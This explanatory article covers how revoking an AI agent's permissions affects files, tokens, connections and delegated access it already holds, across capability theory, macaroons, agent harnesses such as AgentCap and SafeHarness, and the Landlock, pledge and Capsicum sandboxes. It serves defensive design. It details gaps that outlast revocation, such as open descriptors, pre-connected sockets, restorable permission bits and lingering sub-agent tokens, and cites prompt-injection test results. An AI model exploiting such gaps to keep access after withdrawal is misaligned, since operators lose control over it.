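# Revoking an AI agent's permissions: what happens to access it already holds

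## What it means to hold a permission, and when it is checked

In computer security, revocation means withdrawing access that a person or program already has. An AI agent, a language model that works through software tools, gains access as it opens files, logs in to services, starts programs and obtains approvals from people. Revoking one of its permissions may only stop the agent from obtaining that access again, or it may also disable what the agent obtained earlier.

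The problem predates AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, considers an owner who revokes a user's access to a file while the user is working in it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file holds sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work. Which happens depends mainly on whether the system checks the permission when a program obtains access, each time the program uses it, or when an action takes effect. It also depends on whether the person who granted the access built in a way to take it back.

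### How an agent uses access

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and gives its arguments, for instance "append this line to deploy.log". The harness, the software around the model that offers it tools, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as text. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a paper on coding agents, treats everything the model writes as a request. A separate component between the model and the tools determines which requests may run, and the model's stated reason for wanting a file does not authorize it to use the file. The tools in that setting include file reads and writes, shell commands, package managers, network fetches and version control.

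Each operation relies on something that the harness, or a program it started, presents to the operating system or a remote service. This section uses three terms to distinguish the parts of this exchange.

A *permission* is a rule that allows a program or agent to perform a kind of operation on a resource, such as "this agent may write to deploy.log". The rule can exist for months without the agent using it.

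A *handle* is any concrete thing an agent holds and presents to use a resource. For example, when a program opens a file, the operating system returns a number called a file descriptor, which the program uses for all later reads and writes. Access tokens and references to tools are handles too.

A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. (The word does not refer here to what an AI model can do.) Saltzer and Schroeder define it as a ticket that counts as "incontestable proof" of the presenter's authorization. A session number is not a capability if the web service that accepts it still checks, at every request, whether the session's owner is allowed to continue.

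Anyone can type a file's name, so the name is neither a handle nor a capability. This matters for language models because, as Santos-Grueiro observes, a path can stay in the model's context after revocation, and the model can go on mentioning the file. The model's authority over the file has ended if no tool call on that file would pass the check without a new grant.

### Lists and capabilities

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, which is a context in which a program runs with certain powers. Each column stands for an object that needs protection. The cell A[i, j] holds the set of operations that domain i may perform on object j. A small matrix for an agent that helps with software releases might look like this:

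| | deploy.log | settings file | test runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | start, stop |
| Agent | read, write | read | start |
| Backup program | read | read | |

In a real system most cells would be empty, so designers rarely store the whole table. They can store it by column, attaching to each object an *access-control list* of who may use it and how. The list for deploy.log names the operator, the agent and the backup program. Or they can store it by row, giving each program a list of capabilities for the objects it may use. In his 1984 book *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, Henry Levy credits the formal definition of a capability to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT. In their design every computation ran with a list of capabilities, and a program referred to each one by its position in the list, so it could not make up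 a reference to something it had never received.

At any given moment the two arrangements hold the same information, but they differ a good deal when someone wants to take access back. Levy's book compares them to two ways of running a safe-deposit box. The bank can keep a list of the people who may open the box and check each visitor's identity, so an owner who stops trusting a friend can have the friend's name removed. Or the bank can issue keys. Keys are less trouble for everyone, and the owner can lend one without visiting the bank, but an owner who asks for the key back may never learn whether the friend made a copy. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Information Security*, write that to revoke a key, the authority must either find the holder and take it, which they judge hard to do, or change the lock and issue new keys to everyone who should still have one, which they judge disruptive.

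Lists have their own weakness because they grant access by identity. According to Levy's book, any program a user runs on a conventional system can reach all of that user's objects. An agent running under a developer's account therefore shares the developer's entry on every list, and nobody can remove the agent without also removing the developer.

Many systems combine the two methods. Lampson describes a hybrid in which a program is checked against the object's list once, receives a capability, and uses that capability for every later access. For files, he notes, this is usually called opening the file. Saltzer and Kaashoek give the example of an invitation-only conference where the organisers check each guest's name at the door and then hand out coupons for lunches and dinners. Removing a guest's name from the list later does not cancel the coupons the guest already has.

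### One log file under three designs

Suppose the agent in the matrix above opens deploy.log for writing at 10:00 and adds a line. At 10:05 the operator withdraws the agent's write permission. At 10:10 it tries to add another line.

**A check only at opening.** The second write succeeds. Unix-style systems work this way for ordinary local files. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, compares the program's user and group numbers with the file's short access-control list. According to Saltzer and Kaashoek, an administrator passes automatically, and otherwise the kernel applies the entry for the file's owner, then the one for its group, then the one for everybody else. If the program passes, it gets a file descriptor. When the program presents that descriptor at 10:10, the kernel checks that the program opened the file for writing and does not consult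 the list again. The operator's change stops new access, but the descriptor keeps working until the program closes the file or exits.

The harness can change this result on the same operating system, even between two tools that may be nearly identical for the model to use. When a file-editing tool opens the file by name, writes one line and closes it, the operating system checks permission at every call, so the 10:10 write fails. If the harness instead keeps a terminal session alive, and a program inside it holds the log open, that program keeps writing.

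**A check at every use.** Lampson describes a file-handling program that checks the matrix whenever a domain tries to read, and refuses if the cell no longer contains "read". The same procedure for writes would refuse the agent's second write, at 10:10, whatever the agent had obtained at 10:00. Saltzer and Schroeder made this a general principle called *complete mediation*: a system should check every access to every object for authority. They advised scepticism about proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result when an authority changes. If the file handler used a copy of the matrix that it refreshed on the hour, it would check the 10:10 write against the 10:00 copy and allow it.

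**Access through an intermediary.** A small forwarding program opens the log, and the agent holds a reference to the forwarder instead of a descriptor for the file. The forwarder, which object-capability designers call a caretaker, passes lines on until the operator switches it off. If the operator does that at 10:05, the second write fails. Editing the file's access-control list instead would not stop the write on a system that checks only at opening, because the forwarder's own descriptor would still work. The forwarder must also be in place from the start, because one that the operator sets up at 10:05 has no effect on a descriptor the agent got by opening the log directly at 10:00.

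| Design | Second write through what the agent holds | New attempt to open the log |
|---|---|---|
| Check only at opening | succeeds | fails |
| Check at every use | fails | fails |
| Forwarder from the start, now off | fails | fails, because the agent never had direct access |

Anyone who tested the withdrawal only by asking the agent to open the file again would get the same answer from all three designs.

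Even if a system checks permission at every use, some time passes between the check and the write. A system has a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw when it checks a condition, the condition changes, and the system then acts as if the check still held. In the log example, the file handler might approve a write just before 10:05 and carry it out just after.

For one line in a log, the interval is tiny and the harm slight. The interval grows when an agent queues work or runs several calls at once. Santos-Grueiro avoids the problem in experiments by handling the model's requests one at a time, and says a concurrent version would need either to behave as though grants, withdrawals and uses happened in a single order, or to check the handle again immediately before the side effect. Without one of these, revocation stops new approvals but not effects the system has already approved.

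Some of this trouble disappears if the agent holds less access to begin with. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* asks that every program and user work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued for it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. With agents, how long they hold privileges matters as much as how many they hold. According to Santos-Grueiro, coding agents often receive broad tool access for an entire task even when only one step needs a particular resource. An agent that needed the log for a single line at 10:00 had no use for an open descriptor at 10:10. If the harness had closed the file after that line, the operator's change would have worked even under the weakest of the three designs.

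### Four questions to ask of any revocation

"The operator revoked the agent's access" can describe any of the outcomes above. The same four questions distinguish these outcomes for files, tokens, tools and approvals.

1. **Can the agent obtain new access?** Removing a rule normally prevents this, provided the agent cannot put the rule back. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that to learn whether a user could ever reach a file, one has to ask whether that user may change the file's permissions, then whether the user may change who may change them, and so on. An agent with write access to the file that stores its own permissions fails this test.

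2. **Can it use the handles it already holds?** This is where the three designs part. The answer can also vary within one agent, which may hold an open file that nobody rechecks alongside a session that a remote service looks up at every request.

3. **Can others use copies it passed on?** Agents hand work to other agents and programs, and may hand over access with it. In a capability system the holder can often do this without the resource's guard taking any part, which Saltzer and Kaashoek count as an advantage for sharing and a drawback for both revocation and audit. Lampson's matrix has a device for the problem, a "copy flag" on each entry that governs whether the holder may transfer it. His reason for including it was that an undebugged program might otherwise give away access indiscriminately. The flag can prevent a copy, but clearing it later does not retrieve one.

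4. **What becomes of data already read and actions already taken?** The 10:00 line stays in the log. Anything the agent read from the file may still be in the model's context, in its notes or in a message to somebody else, and closing the file does not remove it from any of these. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control over information after its release as a separate and more demanding goal, which they called putting strings on information. Their example was a system named ADEPT, which kept track of the classification of every input used to make a file and gave the output the highest level among them. In 1975 they described such systems as rare and their mechanisms as incomplete.

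## How an agent's permissions are narrowed, and why that differs from revocation

Operators often don't want to remove all of an agent's access. The agent that writes to deploy.log may still need to read it, or to let a helper read it for ten minutes. Attenuation means making a weaker version of a permission or capability, one that allows fewer operations, covers fewer resources or expires sooner.

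Security engineers use "narrowing" for two different operations. In the first, the holder of a token makes a weaker copy for somebody else and keeps the original at full strength, so the holder loses no access. In the second, an operator or the harness lowers the limit on what an agent may do from now on. This does take access away from the agent, but it affects handles the agent already holds, such as the open descriptor for deploy.log, only if some component checks each use against the current limit.

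### A weaker copy for a sub-agent

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) proposed a kind of token that is easy to copy with narrower permissions. A macaroon is a bearer token, like a web cookie, so it works for whoever presents it, but it also carries a list of conditions called caveats. The service grants a request only if the request meets every caveat.

The construction relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work out the key from the value.

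1. The service picks a secret root key K and a public identifier, for instance a random number, that lets it find K again later.
2. It computes s0 = HMAC(K, identifier). The identifier and s0 together form a macaroon with no caveats.
3. To add a caveat c1, the holder computes s1 = HMAC(s0, c1), puts c1 on the list and replaces s0 with s1. A further caveat c2 gives s2 = HMAC(s1, c2), and so on.
4. When a macaroon arrives with a request, the service looks up K, recomputes the chain over the listed caveats and compares its result with the value in the macaroon. If the two match, it tests each caveat against the request.

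A macaroon contains only the last value in the chain. That value proves that nobody has tampered with the list, and it is also the key for the next caveat, so any holder can add a caveat without contacting the service. Nobody can remove one, because dropping c2 from a macaroon that holds s2 would require s1, and the hash cannot be reversed to recover it. Deleting the text of c2 while keeping s2 makes the comparison in step 4 fail. López-Alt (2013) formally defined security for these tokens in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues credit her with complete proofs for three versions of the construction.

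Suppose a logging service gives the agent a macaroon with three caveats: "file = deploy.log", "operation is read or write" and "time before 18:00". Its last value is s3. At 10:00 the agent wants a sub-agent to search the log for errors, so it computes

s4 = HMAC(s3, "operation is read")

s5 = HMAC(s4, "time before 10:10")

and sends the sub-agent the identifier, all five caveats and s5. It keeps s3 to itself.

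| Time | Token presented | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | sub-agent's (s5) | read | allowed |
| 10:05 | sub-agent's (s5) | write | refused, because the sub-agent may only read |
| 10:11 | sub-agent's (s5) | read | refused, because the ten minutes are over |
| 10:11 | agent's (s3) | write | allowed |

The sub-agent gains no extra access by adding "time before 12:00", because all the caveats must hold at once. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for macaroons used with OAuth (a standard for giving programs access to online accounts), where the token expires at the earliest of its original expiry time and any that holders have added.

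The agent's own token is unchanged, so the agent can still write to the log until 18:00. Making a weaker copy therefore does not protect an operator who has begun to distrust the agent. The agent could add caveats to its own token, but the stronger version still works as long as s3 remains anywhere in the agent's memory or files. The sub-agent's limits also hold only if it cannot get s3, which is hard to guarantee if the two agents share a workspace.

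Instead of deriving a copy, the agent could have forwarded the sub-agent's requests through an intermediary or asked the service to issue a new, restricted token. Birgisson and colleagues prefer deriving a copy because it avoids the delay and traffic of both. But a derived macaroon cannot be switched off the way an intermediary such as the forwarder in front of deploy.log can be. Once the sub-agent has s5, the agent cannot recall it before 10:10.

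The agent can keep the ability to withdraw the sub-agent's access by adding a *third-party caveat* to the token, a condition that another service must confirm with a proof. Birgisson and colleagues suggest using a service that checks for revocation. To withdraw access, the agent would tell that service to stop issuing proofs, and the access would end when the last proof expired, perhaps within seconds. The agent has to add the caveat before it hands over the token, for the same reason that a forwarder has to be in place from the start.

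### A lower limit for an agent already at work

A system that checks every use of a handle allows a request only if both the handle and the agent's limit at that time allow it.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that checks the ceiling on an agent's permissions at every tool call. The paper sorts tools into five risk tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. At the start of a session, the harness issues a signed "capability token" for each tool within the current ceiling. Each token has a lifetime and a maximum number of calls. Holding a token is not enough to use the tool, because before each call the harness updates the ceiling, then checks that the token is still valid and that the tool's tier is within the ceiling.

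Suppose the agent has a token for 20 calls to a network tool and has used three. A judge model, a second language model that reviews proposed actions, then marks an action as unsafe. The ceiling on the agent's permissions drops one step, which blocks destructive tools but not the network tool. A second unsafe verdict lowers the ceiling again and blocks network tools too. The next network call fails, although the token has 17 calls left and has not expired.

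By design, then, an earlier grant in SafeHarness stops working when the ceiling drops. For an operator, this is closer to a suspension than a revocation, because the grant can come back. The ceiling rises by one step after a run of safe actions (Lin and colleagues give five as an example). Their procedure does not delete a token when the ceiling drops, so the remaining 17 calls become usable again if the token has not expired.

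Lin and colleagues' main results do not isolate this case. They ran the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 200 safety-critical agent tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, both without attacks and under five kinds of attack. With the simplest harness and the model's non-thinking mode, protection reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 51.18% to 28.74% and attack success from 49.20% to 26.40%. Those figures measure the combined effect of input filtering, the judge model, the tool limits and rollback. The total of 1,152 blocked actions does not separate tokens that met a lower ceiling from calls that the judge refused.

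Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes six ways a policy engine can respond to a proposed action. One of them, called Narrow, lowers the limit on the agent's rights and lets it go ahead. For example, if an agent picks a mail tool that can read a whole mailbox when its task concerns a single thread, Narrow would reduce the tool's access to what the task needs.

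The engine keeps a set of what the agent may do. Tallam calls the entries capabilities, but they are closer to permissions in the sense used here, because the engine looks them up. Narrow removes entries from the set, and the engine checks every later step against the smaller set. An agent that could write at 10:00 may therefore no longer be able to after a Narrow at 10:05, as long as its calls still go through the engine.

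Narrowing an agent's permissions may not narrow all the access it already holds. The engine sends instructions to four layers of ordinary company infrastructure: networks, identity, the machines that run the agent, and data. The identity layer issues short-lived credentials that match the agent's rights. If it issued one before the narrowing, and the agent can present it directly to a remote service, that service may continue to accept the old scope. Tallam requires the narrowing to reach every layer that depends on the agent's rights, the identity layer in particular. The reference implementation cannot show whether this works, because it models the four layers instead of connecting to real ones. In one replayed attack, an agent read a confidential document and then tried to send a message outside the company. The engine correctly responded with Narrow, but the replay did not test what happens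 to a credential issued earlier.

A simpler arrangement is to give the agent no token at all. In AC4A, an access-control framework by Sharma and Grossman (2026), the user keeps a list of active permissions, such as "read, June 2026" for a calendar. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the calendar application determines which permissions the call needs. The framework allows the call only if the active permissions together cover everything it needs. For an agent that works through a web browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent may not use and re-evaluates the page whenever the permissions change.

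An AC4A user can add or remove permissions at any time, and a removal applies from the next call. Because an agent can do anything that at least one active permission allows, adding a narrower permission does not reduce its access. If a user has granted write access to all of 2026 and then adds write access to October, AC4A flags the October permission as redundant. If the October permission came first, both remain active, and removing it leaves October open through the permission for the year. To limit the agent to October, the user must remove the permission for the year and have one for October in place. With macaroons, by contrast, each caveat that a holder adds can only restrict the token.

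A removed permission can also return without the user doing anything. In AC4A's YOLO mode, when a call is refused, a language model works out what permission the call needed and grants it automatically, and the agent tries again. A removal might therefore last only until the agent's next attempt. Sharma and Grossman write that YOLO offers no security beyond a log of what the agent added.

Sharma and Grossman's two case studies begin with no permissions and add them one by one, without removing any. One protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game, and the other has an agent book a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With read access to June 2026, for example, the booking agent could not look at July or create an event on 29 June. The studies show that calls fail before a grant and succeed after it. The checking procedure implies that calls would fail again after a removal,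 but Sharma and Grossman did not test this.

### When a parent agent loses access it has passed on

When an operator withdraws an agent's access, its sub-agents lose theirs only if the system also checks the parent's current access when it checks the sub-agent's. Even without this check, the operator may well assume that the sub-agents have lost access.

With macaroons, the agent's token and the sub-agent's copy are both derived from the root key K. If the service discards K, both fail at the next request. But if the operator only makes the agent delete its own token, the sub-agent's copy still works, because the service recomputes the whole chain from K whether or not anyone still holds s3.

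Tallam's architecture keeps an explicit record of who delegated to whom. Each link in the record names an agent or person and gives the set of rights Kᵢ which that party held when it delegated, the time, and a lifetime. The rights of the agent at the end of the chain are the intersection of all these sets, leaving out anything that has expired:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose the operator may read, write and delete, the agent may read and write, and the sub-agent may only read. The intersection of these permissions is {read}. At 10:05 the operator withdraws the agent's right to read. When the sub-agent makes a request at 10:06, the engine computes the intersection again and still gets {read}, because K₁ records the permissions the agent held when it delegated at 10:00.

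Tallam deliberately has the engine judge a delegation by what the delegator could legitimately pass on at the time, whatever the delegator has gained or lost since. This sensibly stops a sub-agent from gaining new rights whenever its parent does, but it also means that the sub-agent does not lose rights when its parent does. Unless the engine narrows the sub-agent's own chain, the sub-agent can keep reading until the delegation expires. Tallam forbids delegations without an end date and requires regular renewal for long-running work, so an operator can at least refuse the next renewal.

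In 5,000 randomly generated chains of up to six links, the reference implementation computed the correct intersection every time, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a right that the parent lacked. Neither test covered removing a right from a parent that had already delegated it.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) makes the child agent's access depend on the parent's current standing. For each proposed tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token tied to one agent, one session, one action and one resource. In their banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Before each call, a separate gateway in front of the tools checks the token, including whether it has expired or been revoked, how many calls remain and which agent is presenting it.

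An agent can delegate by signing a token for a child within the same session. If the parent's token has action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry time e and remaining delegation depth d, the child's must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The child can get fewer calls or less time, but it always gets the same action on the same resource. A supervisor with a token for writing to deploy.log could not turn it into the read-only version from the macaroon example. To delegate read access, the supervisor would need a read token of its own.

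When a worker calls a tool, the gateway starts from the worker's token and follows the chain up to the one that the policy engine issued. It checks the signature and looks for a revocation at every link, and a single revoked link invalidates the chain. The gateway does not rely on a remembered result from an earlier check. If the operator revokes the supervisor's token at 10:05, then, the worker's next call fails. (The operating-system kernel seL4 deals with the same problem by deleting the derived capabilities themselves.)

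Only revocation passes down the chain in this way. The gateway checks that a child's limits fit within a snapshot of its parent's limits taken at the moment of delegation, so tightening the supervisor's limits later would not restrict the worker. To give the worker fewer calls or less time, an operator has to revoke a link and have the supervisor delegate again.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. In both test sets, text returned by a tool contains instructions from an attacker.

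| Test set and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 65.37% |

Each figure comes from a single run. On InjecAgent, the agents finished fewer of the users' own tasks with the protection in place. More importantly for revocation, these tests measure whether AgentCap refuses calls that an attacker wants, not whether it disables access that an agent already has.

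Two smaller tests are more relevant. In controlled scenarios, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to enlarge delegated access or reuse it in an unrelated session, and a suite of 593 software tests covers delegation and revocation, among other functions. But Suresh and Gao give no separate result for a child that presents its token after the parent has lost its own, so the claim that the child's call fails rests mainly on the design. They do show that the check is fast, with a median time of 151.4 microseconds for a three-level delegation chain.

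AgentCap can also revoke access without waiting for an operator. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8 by default. Every anomalous outcome, such as a refused request, cuts the score by 30%, so three in a row lower it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. Under the default settings, the agent loses write access after the second and all access after the third, when AgentCap also sandboxes it. Its live tokens then stop working because the gateway checks for revocations at every call, and it can't get new ones because the policy engine issues none to a sandboxed agent. If the agent is a supervisor, its workers' delegated tokens also stop working.

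Before that point, an agent can still use a token that it could no longer get. The banking policy requires a trust score of at least 0.8 for sending money, but the policy engine applies that minimum only when it issues a token. After one anomaly the agent's score is 0.560, so it cannot get a new token for a transfer. A token it already holds still works, because AgentCap has not yet revoked anything and the gateway does not check the score. The token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, so the exposure is at most one transfer, but a policy with longer-lived tokens would leave more exposure. Suresh and Gao also tested 23 configurations of the trust settings and found that sandboxing took between one and ten anomalies. They do not report whether the gateway then refused a token that the agent still held.

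## What one-way restrictions in operating systems do to files and connections already open

The harnesses described so far check an agent's tool calls. But once a tool call has started a shell command, the command can open files and contact servers without further checks by the harness. The harness needs the operating system to limit what the command can do.

Linux, OpenBSD and FreeBSD each let a process, which is a running program, restrict its own access in ways it can later tighten but not loosen. Most of these one-way restrictions stop the process from obtaining new access but leave its open files and connections working. However, FreeBSD's Capsicum can remove rights from a descriptor, the process's handle for an open file or connection, and Linux's seccomp and, to a lesser degree, OpenBSD's pledge can block operations on one.

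### Why the limits only tighten

These restrictions protect users from their own programs. A flaw in a program that reads web pages or documents from strangers may let a malicious file take control of the program. *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Anderson, 2017) gives the example of a word processor that has been taken over. It may still be able to corrupt the files it was writing, but it should not be able to search the user's home directory for private keys.

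The kernel cannot distinguish a program's original code from code that an attacker has injected into the same process. Both make system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things like open a file or send data, under the same identity. If the program could make a call that lifted the restriction, the attacker could make it too, so the designers provide no such call. On most of these systems, child processes also start under their parent's limits, because otherwise the attacker could escape by launching a new program.

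A program normally opens the files and connections it needs, then restricts itself before handling untrusted data. Its open descriptors must keep working after the restriction, or it could not do its job. But it can no longer access anything it failed to open beforehand. In *Capsicum* (2010), Watson, Anderson and colleagues restricted the packet-capture program tcpdump by adding two lines of code. The program could then no longer look up host names, because a system library tried to read its settings file only after the restriction had taken effect. They fixed this by switching to a library that sends the lookups to a separate local service.

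### Landlock: a check when the file is opened

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a process limit which files and network ports it can reach. According to the kernel documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process first lists the kinds of access to deny by default, such as writing to files. It then adds rules that allow some of them in particular directories or on particular TCP ports (TCP is the protocol behind most internet connections). Finally, it enforces the resulting ruleset on itself. Landlock does not restrict kinds of access left off this list, except that every ruleset blocks moving a file to a different directory, or linking to it from one, unless a rule allows this.

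Files and directories that the process opened before the last step are exempt. Landlock checks the right to read or write only at opening, like the weakest of the three designs in the deploy.log example. A command that opened the log for writing at 10:00 can therefore keep writing after a ruleset takes effect at 10:05, although it cannot open the log again.

The rights to truncate a file (shorten or empty it) and to send control commands to a device work the same way. The kernel decides whether a descriptor carries them when the process opens the file or device. A process can therefore hold two descriptors for the same file with different rights. If the ruleset allows writing but not truncation, the process can empty the log through the descriptor it opened at 10:00 but not through one opened at 10:06. This difference remains if the process sends the descriptors to another process, even one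 that Landlock does not restrict.

Exempt descriptors include some that a programmer may not think of as open files. A command usually starts with three descriptors for its input, output and error messages, and in a terminal all three may lead to the terminal device. Salaün notes that the limit on device control does not affect these descriptors. Terminals have traditionally accepted control commands that let one process influence others on the same terminal. Modern Linux systems require administrator rights for these commands, although this requirement is configurable for one of them. For older systems, Salaün recommends closing the inherited terminal descriptors or reopening them without the device-control right.

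Landlock also does not restrict existing connections. Its TCP rules cover only connecting to a remote port and binding to a local one (claiming it for incoming connections). A process does neither when it sends more data over a connection it made earlier.

Salaün explains this for local sockets, the endpoints that programs on one machine use to exchange data. A ruleset can "scope" a process so that it cannot connect to certain local sockets created outside its sandbox. A process that had already connected to one can keep sending. If the process had a socket but never connected it, Landlock treats each send as a new connection and blocks it. So a command that connected at 10:00 to a build service outside the sandbox can still send that service instructions at 10:10. If the service writes files on request, the command can use it to write files that the command's own rules forbid.

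### How Landlock limits add up

Each ruleset that a process enforces adds a new layer on top of the earlier ones. A layer grants access to a file if at least one of its rules on the path to that file does. The process may use the file only if every layer and the ordinary file permissions grant the access. Rules within a layer combine like the active permissions in AC4A, where any one is enough, and the layers combine like the caveats on a macaroon.

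Suppose a harness starts a command with a layer that allows reading and writing in the project directory. The command later adds a second layer that allows reading in the project but writing only in its "tmp" folder, so it can now write only there. Adding a third layer that allows writing everywhere changes nothing, because the second still blocks writing outside "tmp". Within a single layer, however, if one rule allows writing in the whole project and another allows only reading in "src", the command can still write in "src", because the rule on the parent directory is enough.

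The kernel accepts at most 16 layers, including those a process inherits. A harness that added a layer at the end of every subtask would reach this limit, and its next attempt to tighten the restrictions would fail with an error. Salaün advises building the ruleset carefully once instead.

A restricted process or thread passes its layers on to any process or thread it creates afterwards, but not to children that already exist. (A thread is one of several strands of execution that share a process's memory and open files.) Until recently, sibling threads were also unaffected, so if one thread of a harness restricted itself, the others kept their full access. Version 8 of the Landlock interface, which the Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)* dates to Linux 7.0, added a flag that applies the new limits to all threads of the process at once.

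The flag also overrides whatever Landlock limits the other threads had, so a thread that had restricted itself more tightly than the caller would apparently end up with the caller's looser limits. On older kernels, a program has to restrict itself before it starts any threads, or have each thread restrict itself.

Landlock closes two other routes around its limits. A process that can attach to another as a debugger can use whatever that process has open, so Landlock lets a restricted process debug only processes under the same or tighter limits. Before an ordinary user's process can restrict itself, it must give up the ability to gain privileges by launching programs such as those that run with an administrator's rights, because a restricted environment might make these programs misbehave.

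Landlock does not restrict some operations, including changing a file's permission bits or owner. If an operator revokes write access to deploy.log by editing its permission bits, an agent running under the account that owns the file can change them back. A Landlock layer would still stop the agent from opening the log for writing, but the restored permission would apply to any program outside the sandbox.

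### pledge and unveil: limits on operations and on paths

OpenBSD's pledge restricts what kinds of operation a process can perform. The *pledge(2)* manual divides the system's functions into about three dozen groups, called promises, and a process names the ones it will still need. The process can drop promises later but cannot get them back.

The smallest useful promise is "stdio", which covers memory management and work on descriptors that are already open. A process that drops to "stdio" at 10:05 can still read and write deploy.log through the descriptor from 10:00. It can also empty the log, because "stdio" allows truncating an open file, but changing the file's permission bits requires a different promise, even through the open descriptor.

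Likewise, the process can still exchange data over a connection it already has, but under "stdio" it cannot open new connections or accept incoming ones, so a socket that was already listening for them becomes useless.

OpenBSD normally kills a process that attempts an operation outside its promises. An attacker who takes over the process can keep writing to the open log indefinitely, but trying to open the log again kills the process and closes its descriptor. A program can ask for an error code instead, in which case the process survives the attempt and its files stay open.

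Launching another program can undo a pledge, which is otherwise one-way. Anderson criticised pledge for this in 2017, because an attacker in a process with the "exec" promise could escape the restriction by starting another program. According to the current manual, a second argument, execpromises, now sets the promises that the next program begins with. But if the first program leaves execpromises unset, the new one still starts without any pledge. A process without the "exec" promise cannot launch programs.

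A companion call, unveil, limits which parts of the file system a process can see. The first call hides everything except the path it names, and further calls can reveal more paths until the program locks the list. OpenBSD's *unveil* manual strongly recommends locking the list. Until then, an attacker who controls the process could also reveal more paths.

The unveil manual describes how unveil affects system calls that take a path, such as those that open or rename a file, but gives no rule for files the process already has open. Writing to deploy.log through an existing descriptor does not look up a path, so unveil does not restrict it. A program launched from an unveiled process starts without any unveils, even if parts of the file system were hidden from its parent. OpenBSD calls it dangerous to hide parts of the file system from arbitrary programs, and intends unveil for programs designed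 to use it.

In May 2026, OpenBSD 7.9 added a limit that applies to the descriptor itself. Some library functions need a few system files, such as those with time-zone data, even in a process that may not open files. OpenBSD used to let any code in the process open these files directly. With the new call, __pledge_open, only the system library can open them. According to the release announcement (OpenBSD, 2026), the process can only read through the resulting descriptor. It cannot use the descriptor to write to the file, shorten it or change its owner, and it cannot send the descriptor to another process. However, the manual lists the null device and the terminal as open for writing too. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Pledge*, an independent review of the mechanism, reports a bypass in which an attacker with administrator rights placed links in the time-zone directory and reached other files through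 them.

A program that captures network packets can lock its capture descriptor to prevent later reconfiguration. Processes with administrator rights could ignore this lock until the same release, which made it apply to them too.

### Capsicum: weakening the descriptor itself

Capsicum, part of FreeBSD, has two mechanisms. The first, capability mode, stops a process from reaching anything by a global name, such as a file by its path, another process by its number, or a server by its network address. Watson and colleagues designed the mode so that a process cannot leave it and its descendants start in it. Open descriptors deliberately keep working, because they are the only way a process in this mode can reach anything.

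A process can also use a descriptor it already holds to get new ones. If it has a directory open, it can open files beneath that directory even in capability mode, as long as it does not use ".." to leave the directory. If it has a listening socket, it can accept new connections. So a process that had the project directory open at 10:05 can still open every file in the project, including files created at 10:30.

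Watson and colleagues call leaked descriptors, which a program still holds after the switch, the key limitation of simply switching an existing program to capability mode. Their example is dhclient, which obtains a computer's network address and runs with administrator rights. It was already split into a privileged and an unprivileged part, but the unprivileged part still held descriptors that let it send arbitrary messages to the system log, change the database of address leases and use a raw network socket. Capability mode would block some control commands on that socket but leave the descriptors open. When the support library libcapsicum starts a sandbox, it closes every descriptor that the programmer has not chosen to keep.

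Memory-mapped files pose a similar problem because a program can map a file into its memory and then change it with ordinary memory writes, without another system call. FreeBSD's *cap_enter(2)* (2023) manual warns programmers to consider inherited access to memory and its contents as well as descriptors.

The second mechanism attaches a list of rights to each descriptor. An ordinary Unix descriptor may let a program change a file's permission bits even if the program opened the file only for reading. Capsicum has about 60 separate rights, including reading, writing and changing permission bits. Each time a process uses a descriptor, the kernel converts the number into a reference to the open file and, at that moment, checks whether the descriptor has the right that the operation needs. Because the kernel checks the rights stored with the descriptor, editing the access-control list for deploy.log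 still has no effect on a descriptor that is already open.

FreeBSD's *cap_rights_limit(2)* manual includes a short program that shows the effect on an open file:

1. The program opens a file in "/tmp" for reading and writing, and the new descriptor starts with all rights.
2. It enters capability mode.
3. It calls cap_rights_limit to reduce the descriptor's rights to reading.
4. It tries to write through the descriptor, and the kernel refuses.
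5. It reads through the same descriptor, which works.

If the program then tried to regain the right to write, the kernel would return an error, because rights on a descriptor can only be reduced.

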